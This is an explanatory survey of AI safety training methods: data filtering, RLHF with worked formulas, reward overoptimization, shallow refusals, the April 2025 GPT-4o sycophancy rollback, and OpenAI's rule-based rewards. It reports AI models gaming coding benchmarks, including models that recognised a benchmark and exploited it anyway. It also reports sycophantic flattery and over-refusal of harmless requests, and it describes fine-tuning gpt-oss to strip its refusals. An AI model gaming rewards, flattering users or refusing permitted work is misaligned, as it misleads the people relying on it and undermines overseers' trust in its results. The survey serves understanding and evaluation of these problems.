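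The models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose. They also became better at recognising toxicity, and their internal activity separated toxic from harmless text more clearly. The team used this separation to "steer" the models, shifting their internal activity away from the toxic direction as they wrote. After steering, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text produced less toxic text than models trained on none. The team argues that a model that has seen few examples of toxicity represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so steering against toxicity also disturbs those ideas.

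A second argument for filtering less comes from research on quality filters, which remove badly written or uninformative pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that using no quality filter can produce the best language model when training text is scarce. The study concerns general performance, not safety, but it suggests that each page a developer removes may make the model perform worse.

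*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that filtering toxic text can backfire. In its tests of models from another group's experiment on filtering harmful text, the filtered models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. The paper's explanation is that toxicity is a tendency that doesn't depend on knowing particular facts, and a model can learn the individual words of an insult from harmless text. Knowing how to modify a virus, however, depends on precise facts from a small number of documents, and a model that was never trained on those documents has no other source for them. The paper presents this explanation as speculation, but it fits the results so far.

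A related worry is that a model might need to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So filtering can make refusal training easier or harder, depending on the method. Even the successful models had trouble telling one medical field from another, so a developer couldn't easily train them to refuse questions about infectious disease while answering questions about neurology.

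### gpt-oss: a release with no service around it

Commercial developers say little about their filters. A researcher quoted in the Fortune (2025) report on *Deep Ignorance* attributed this to competition and fear of copyright claims. Filtering practices also vary. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the training text, and leaves filters for specific harms to future models.

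In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Because people could run these models outside any service OpenAI controlled, it had only filtering and post-training to rely on. OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content that it had built for GPT-4o, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. It also trained the models to refuse harmful requests.

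In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) then simulated an attack on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, by a skilled group with millions of dollars to spend on computing. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its other abilities intact. They went on to train it on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and on cybersecurity challenges.

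The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on three of four in-house biology tests and beat it by one point on the fourth. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level for biology. On tests by SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3. It also scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models.

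The filtering seems to have contributed little to this result. The team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After the team trained both to stop refusing, the two models did about equally well on biology. Casper and colleagues count this as a case of ineffective filtering. The comparison is weaker than those in the two experiments because gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models. It also tests the halving of biology text more than the removal of dangerous text, and a model can learn a lot from half of a very large dataset.

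OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the company's reasons for releasing the model. Its internal safety group concluded that even a well-equipped attacker could not raise the model to the "High" level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. OpenAI therefore justified the release mainly by the model's limited ability, and would need a different argument to release a more capable model. Casper and colleagues reported that gpt-oss-120b was downloaded more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not recall any of those copies.

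OpenAI let outsiders examine the tests before the release. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether it should release the model. When METR asked what results would have put the model in the "High" category, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not tell METR what they were.

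## Training on human preferences: InstructGPT and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Data filtering limits what a model knows, and post-training shapes how it uses that knowledge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has been a central post-training method since OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the work about eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers had already used human feedback to train simulated robots and improve summaries, but OpenAI applied it to almost anything a customer might ask.

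InstructGPT was trained from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. When the researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, it produced three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

### Demonstrations, rankings and a learned reward

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It chose them partly for how well they spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own.

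The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, and the resulting model could follow instructions reasonably well.

Next came the rankings. For about 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers, contractors put between four and nine answers in order from best to worst. Each ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. The difference between two rewards gives the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

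$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If the rewards are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Rewards of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same result. To train the reward model, OpenAI minimised the loss

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,E\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

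where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights and $E$ is an average over the data. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater did prefer the first answer. If the rater preferred the second, it is 1.31, and training corrects the two rewards more strongly.

In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody rated these answers individually, so the reward model stood in for the contractors. PPO maximised

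$$E\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,E_{\text{pre-training text}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the starting model, which was trained on the demonstrations. The term with $\beta$ penalizes $\pi$ for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi$ is twice as likely as the starting model to write a certain answer, the penalty is $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. Averaged over the answers $\pi$ writes, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained mostly on the starting model's answers and may score very different ones inaccurately.

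The term with $\gamma$ mixes ordinary pre-training text into the training. Without it, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some reading and translation tests, and adding it reversed most of the decline. This entire last step took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3.

### Better answers, with small gains in safety

On customers' prompts, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. In tasks that required the model to stick to information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This suggests that RLHF changes more than a model's style, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also takes that view.

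The safety results were more modest. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT also showed no improvement on two tests of social bias, which measured how strongly a model favoured one of two sentences, such as a stereotyped one over its counterpart. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful made it more biased by this measure.

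OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. It hadn't yet tried to teach the model to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. RLHF had made the model better at what the raters rewarded. It could also teach refusals, as it later did for GPT-4, but only if the raters rewarded them.

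### Whose preferences?

The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and three quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so it usually couldn't tell a widely shared preference from one contractor's taste.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the reward model had merely learned the habits of particular raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward model predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters it had learned from. The small drop suggests that the model did not depend heavily on individual quirks, but the test provides little evidence about how people from other backgrounds would have chosen.

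The raters' preferences also partly reflected those of OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers acknowledged that they had aligned the model with a particular group of people, not with "human values" in general.

A model can pick up faults from the instructions given to raters or from gaps in its training prompts. OpenAI had asked raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the researchers suspected that this made InstructGPT hedge. When they asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. It could also go along with a mistaken question. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

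OpenAI's Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that raters who lack precise instructions about refusals use their own judgement, and the resulting model can be too cautious or sound judgmental.

### Optimising the reward too far

Even with ideal raters, a reward model only estimates their preferences. A language model trained against it for long enough can learn to produce answers that score well because the estimate is wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures this effect.

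Doing this with people would have required a huge number of judgements, so the researchers instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised answers against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

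At first both scores rose. After a certain point the proxy score went on rising while the gold score fell. The researchers described the gold score $R$ in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, and for reinforcement learning, they found

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

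The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Broadly, $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, $d = a/b$. In the second, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it successfully at 60,000.

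Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. A KL penalty like InstructGPT's kept the language model closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. The researchers cautioned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

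A developer working with real people has no gold score during training, so it has to keep collecting fresh human judgements or guess where the peak is. The experiment also leaves out flaws in the preferences themselves, because it treated the gold model as right by definition. The decline came entirely from the proxy's failure to copy that model. If human raters consistently prefer something bad for them, a reward model that copies their preferences perfectly will reward it too.

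The problem also affects some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the language model on the comparisons themselves instead of using a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged quality. The benefit of extra preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but did not find a precise law for its effect.

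Developers of coding models often use hidden tests instead of human opinion, and reward the model when its program passes. But a program can pass without doing what the user wanted. *SpecBench* (2026) reports a gap between measured and real performance that widened as agents took more steps to improve their score. On one set of tasks, Kernel-Bench, three models gamed the measure at rates of about 70% to 84%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate. The same model had a rate of 0% in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where the worst model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reached 13.9%. A model's rate on one benchmark therefore doesn't reliably show how honest it is in general.

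Newer models do not reliably commit fewer violations. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that violations generally increased from one release to the next before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, though it warns that the rates depend on how many loopholes each task offers. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that some models recognised that they were in a benchmark and exploited it anyway.

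### Refusals that act on the first few words

A model can also satisfy a reward by changing little more than the first few tokens of its answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared released chat models with the base models they were made from. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers compared the chat model's predictions with the base model's at each token of a harmful answer, the difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

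Those opening words alone can prevent most harmful answers. The Llama base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal and let the model continue, the figure fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned in pre-training that text starting with a refusal rarely goes on to give the instructions. A model can therefore do well on a safety test after training that changes little more than how its answers begin.

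Neither demonstrations nor RLHF does much to teach the model more than this. People who write example refusals start with the refusal, since nobody would naturally write half of a harmful answer and then decline. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers written by the language model. Once the language model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful beginning, so training rarely teaches it to recover from one.

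Qi and colleagues argue that this shallowness helps explain several known jailbreaks and the ease with which further training removes refusals. They trained a model on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made it more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training a model on preferences in stages. This suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens. Shallow refusals thus seem to result from how developers have usually trained models, not from an unavoidable limit of training on preferences.

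### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had added the model to ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. An update in April 2025 made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

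By then OpenAI was training its models on a combination of rewards for such things as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included newer data and changed how the model used memories of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

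Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy.

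OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' unease. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check on this particular change because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings will make a model more flattering, and testing on their ratings will then make it look improved. The training and the test were therefore likely to fail together. The expert testers used a different kind of evidence, and theirs was the only check that showed any sign of the problem.

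OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the service gives the model, to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had been fully in place for roughly three days. OpenAI could withdraw it this quickly because the model ran on the company's own computers.

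### What OpenAI changed

Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, whereas sycophancy harms people who are using the product as intended. OpenAI said it would now treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even if the evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models in an early "alpha" phase. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to explain even small updates in future, including their known limitations.

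These rules apply more to the decision to release a model than to the training that made it sycophantic. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to refine its training and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that fully solving the problem would require substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

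GPT-4o remained popular with some users. OpenAI withdrew it when GPT-5 came out, then restored it for paying users who missed its warmth. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). According to The Decoder, a technology news site, that could still have meant hundreds of thousands of people, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions. Altman acknowledged that some users loved the model and that it had harmed others.

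### Do people teach models to flatter?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that human feedback favours agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this would make a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the reward model gives every answer that agrees with a user's false claim exactly one point more than every answer that corrects it. If the starting model agrees with a share $p$ of false claims, the trained model's share $p'$ satisfies

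$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a model that agreed 20% of the time before training will agree 40% of the time afterwards. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.5$, the rate will rise to 65%. A model that began at 1% rises only to 2.7% with $\beta = 1$, so agreement increases much less in a model that already answers confidently from its own knowledge. Real rewards vary from answer to answer, and a few flattering answers with very high scores can matter more than the average. Shapira and colleagues found rewards that favoured agreement on a considerable share of prompts. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

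In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured how strongly people prefer agreement in three collections of human comparisons. For each pair of answers, they checked whether the preferred one validated the user more or less than the other. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred answer was more validating 35.5% of the time and less validating 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathered judgements from people in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared in cases where the user was right.

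This partly defends RLHF, because if raters only slightly favour agreement, and often for good reason, human feedback need not produce a sycophantic model. But Shapira and colleagues' result shows how optimisation can turn a modest bias into a large change in behaviour, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the data to test whether this happens. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena showed a 23.4-point gap in favour of validating answers, while Community Alignment showed a 2.3-point gap against them. Chatbot Arena's votes are probably the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, because they come from ordinary users choosing what they like.

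Replacing human graders with an AI does not always prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning agreement. Some of the instructions rewarded agreement anyway, and those for "social harmony" favoured leaving even factual errors uncorrected. A small model trained on instructions that emphasised such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for instructions that emphasised the opposite values. The team had deliberately chosen values likely to cause problems, so the usual effect may be smaller.

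Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

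Sycophantic advice may do less harm to people's decisions than experts expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people problems such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. The participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the problem with an AI model. The model gave 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no AI to talk to. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the two sides to move further apart.

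This is probably because the model also supplied useful facts and some opposing arguments, and people discounted its flattery. When the researchers instructed the model to be more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but still did not drive them further apart than having no chat. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to conflict with the A/B test of GPT-4o, where users liked the update. However, the experiment concerned short, mostly impersonal decisions, whereas OpenAI was worried about people who relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

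Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening questions to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on choices with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat, and found signs of improvement for only one way of asking. Older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?" to a statement than when the user asked a neutral question. In five of six model families, the newest releases agreed less. But when users said they had already chosen an option, agreement rose by 24 points on average and in 105 of the 106 models.

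Parikh also tested open models at successive stages of training. Post-training made every one of them agree more with a stated preference. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of stating a preference grew from 19 to 42 points at the DPO stage, which fits the suspicion that preference training encourages agreement. None of these open models showed the newer commercial models' resistance to "right?", and Parikh could not identify the training that had produced it. If developers had trained against questions of that form, a release test that used the same wording would miss the sycophancy that other wordings still produced. Parikh therefore recommends changing the wording of such tests with each release.

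## Rule-based rewards: OpenAI's experiment with graded safety rules

Human raters reward answers they like, and a developer's instructions only partly control this. When raters working for Mu and colleagues ranked answers to requests about self-harm, some preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is little use to someone in another country. Correcting such a preference can mean collecting the rankings again. With a rule-based reward, the developer can instead edit the written rules that the grader applies.

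### GPT-4's multiple-choice rubric

OpenAI's 2023 version, the rule-based reward model (RBRM), was GPT-4 with a set of instructions. It received an answer from the model being trained, sometimes the user's prompt, and a rubric that people had written as a multiple-choice question. In OpenAI's simplest example, the RBRM classified the answer as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as evasive or rambling), an answer containing disallowed content, or a safe answer that did not refuse.

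The reward depended on both the prompt and the category, because GPT-4 had to refuse harmful prompts and answer safe ones. The safe prompts included the near-identical but harmless rewrites of disallowed requests, so a model that refused every prompt containing the word "bomb" would do badly.

OpenAI's system card also shows part of a longer rubric with 18 options, built around three yes-or-no questions: whether the message is a refusal, whether it gives reasons, and whether it contains harmful content. The first option describes a refusal that only apologizes and says it can't comply. It excludes refusals that use the word "we" or mention OpenAI's policies. The grader gave the letter of its chosen option before its explanation, so the explanation could help a person check the grade but could not improve the choice.

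The ordinary reward model sometimes preferred answers that scored poorly on the rubric, so OpenAI rewrote some of the conflicting preference data and calculated how much weight the grader's signal needed to override those preferences. Refusals were still inconsistent. GPT-4 sometimes allowed image-generation requests in Morse code that it refused in English.

### From yes-or-no questions to a reward

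OpenAI did not report how much the RBRM contributed to GPT-4's safety. In 2024 Mu and colleagues described a more elaborate version and compared it with training on human safety data. They had noticed that language models are more accurate when they answer one narrow question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when they rate an answer against a long policy, so they broke the policy into small questions.

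OpenAI's example content policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A separate behaviour policy assigned one of three responses to each kind of request. A "hard refusal" is a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A "soft refusal", for people who may harm themselves, acknowledges the person's feelings and declines to describe methods. The model should comply with all other requests, including requests to classify or summarise text about a harmful subject.

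To turn these policies into a reward, the researchers first wrote 21 propositions, each either true or false of a given answer. One is "Response contains a short apology", and another is that the answer uses judgmental language about the user's request.

A grader model then assessed each proposition, answering only yes or no. The researchers used the probability it gave to each word, which carries more information than the answer alone. They chose a helpful-only model as the grader because such models had proved more precise at labelling disallowed content.

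Next, the researchers grouped the propositions into five classes: ideal, acceptable with stylistic flaws, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. To find the probability that an answer belonged to a class, they multiplied the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescaled the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose the ideal class required only an apology and a statement of inability, and the grader gave the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.95. The class would then receive 0.855 before rescaling.

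The probabilities of the propositions and classes are the features, written $\phi_i$. There were 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for prompts the model should answer. Each feature has a weight $w_i$, and the weighted sum is added to the ordinary reward $R_{\text{rm}}$, which comes from a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness. For a prompt $p$ and an answer $c$, the total is

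$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c).$$

To find the weights, the researchers needed sets of answers with a known order. They had a helpful-only model write four answers to each prompt. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals (such as a judgmental one) and an answer with the disallowed content. The rules determined the ranking. The researchers then chose the weights that minimised the hinge loss

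$$L(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_a,\,c_b)\in D} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big),$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons and $c_a$ is the answer that should rank higher. The loss for a pair falls to zero once the better answer leads by at least one point.

Suppose the ordinary reward model scores a disallowed answer 3 and a refusal 1. The loss is $1 + 3 - 1 = 3$. If the rules add 2.5 to the refusal's score and subtract 1.5 from the disallowed answer's, the totals become 3.5 and 1.5. The expression is now $1 + 1.5 - 3.5 = -1$, so the loss is 0.

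Because the two rewards are added together, the rules do not guarantee that the refusal scores higher. If the ordinary reward model had given the disallowed answer a 6, that answer's total would have been 4.5, still higher than the refusal's. Fitting the weights to the particular reward model in use makes such cases rarer.

Because there are so few weights to fit, this step takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough. The language model then trains on the total reward with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT.

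### Human evaluation: 97.1 against 91.7

The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the wording of the grader's questions. The training used about 6,700 prompts, selected with the help of a moderation model. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on human safety data for the same prompts. Experienced annotators produced four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The researchers trained a third model only on helpfulness data.

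The researchers then judged the three models' answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model had produced each answer. They considered 283 of the prompts harmless and thought the other 70 required a hard refusal.

| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data added | 100% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

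The F1 score combines the two percentages, $a$ and $b$, as $2ab/(a+b)$. A model therefore loses about as much for a rise in over-refusals as for an equal rise in unsafe answers. The model with no safety training scored higher than the one trained on human safety data, although only the latter gave no unsafe answers. This makes the score a poor guide for a developer who thinks one kind of error is much worse than the other.

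For the rule-based model, the published percentages match 9 unsafe answers out of 330 and 8 over-refusals out of 268 harmless prompts. The model trained on human safety data gave no unsafe answers but over-refused 41 times. Choosing it over the rule-based model would have meant 9 fewer unsafe answers and 33 more over-refusals. On this mix of prompts, a developer should prefer it if one unsafe answer is more than about 3.7 times as bad as one over-refusal. That threshold seems low for requests about weapons, but perhaps not for requests for crude jokes.

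Most of the prompts in the human evaluation were harmless, which makes every model look safer than it would on harmful requests alone. Mu and colleagues also tested the models on 790 prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe, taken from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. By the team's own automatic measure, the helpfulness-only model gave unsafe answers about 31% of the time, the rule-based model 4% and the human-data model 0.2%.

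It is less certain that human data must cause so much over-refusal. The team's first attempt produced a model that refused every safe prompt in the test. Only a third of the safe prompts in the training data came with a refusal that annotators had rated badly, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers added more badly rated refusals and trained again. The 84.70% comes from this corrected model, and better data might have raised it further. But rules still have an advantage here, because a grader can penalise a needless refusal the first time the model produces one.

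A developer can also combine rule-based rewards with a reward model trained on human safety data. In smaller models, adding the rule-based rewards cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points but made unsafe answers somewhat more common. When the team cut the human safety data to 518 answers, the number labelled for the rules, the resulting model did slightly worse on both measures than the rule-based one.

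### The grader's accuracy

The method works only if the grader can answer the questions correctly. On the labelled answers, the smallest grader was right 43.78% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The next two sizes reached 68.05% and 74.84%, and the largest, about the size of GPT-4, reached 93.63%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers had used the same answers to improve the questions.

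Accuracy varied widely between propositions, which the averages don't show. The second-largest grader was right only 29% of the time about whether an answer stated an inability to comply, a basic part of a refusal. The largest was right 98% of the time on that question and 97% on disallowed content, but only 83% on whether an answer fully met the request.

In this experiment, weaker graders made the trained model refuse more harmless requests, while its safety stayed about the same. With other rules, a weak grader might also make the model less safe, because one that often missed disallowed content could reward the model for producing it.

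The team's main automatic test also used the grader's propositions. It used new prompts and replaced the fitted weights with simple yes-or-no cut-offs, but an error by the grader could still raise both the training reward and the test score. Mu and colleagues acknowledged this risk, though there is little sign that it distorted their conclusions. The rule-based model scored 93.95% for safety and 94.95% for not over-refusing on the automatic test, lower than the human judges' figures on other prompts. On the WildChat prompts, Meta's separate classifier, Llama Guard, rated 95.19% of the rule-based model's answers safe, compared with 96.03% by the team's measure. The model trained on human safety data was the safest by both measures.

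None of these tests examined how deep the refusals went. The ideal hard refusal contains only an apology and a statement of inability, so a model can earn the reward without learning to stop halfway through a harmful answer. The reward therefore probably does little to correct the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues described.

### Where the written rules enter training

Other developers had trained models on written rules before OpenAI, but they relied on human judgements or synthetic data to apply the rules. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), had rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". People tried to make it break a particular rule, and annotators judged whether it had. DeepMind trained a reward model on these judgements and used it alongside an ordinary preference model. When people attacked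 Sparrow this way, it broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations. According to Mu and colleagues, people annotated more than 14,000 conversations for this work.

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model replaces many of the human judges. It uses a list of written principles to revise answers and to choose between pairs of them. Its choices are used to train a reward model, so during reinforcement learning the principles affect training only through what the reward model has learned from those choices. Mu and colleagues object that a general principle, such as choosing the less harmful response, leaves the AI judge to decide what counts as harmful. They also warn that a dataset may not accurately reflect the rules it was meant to follow, as happened with their own human data.

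In OpenAI's method, a grader applies the rules to each new answer during reinforcement learning, and its scores go directly into the reward. This works without first turning the rules into a dataset for the reward model, and the model being trained is not given the rules.

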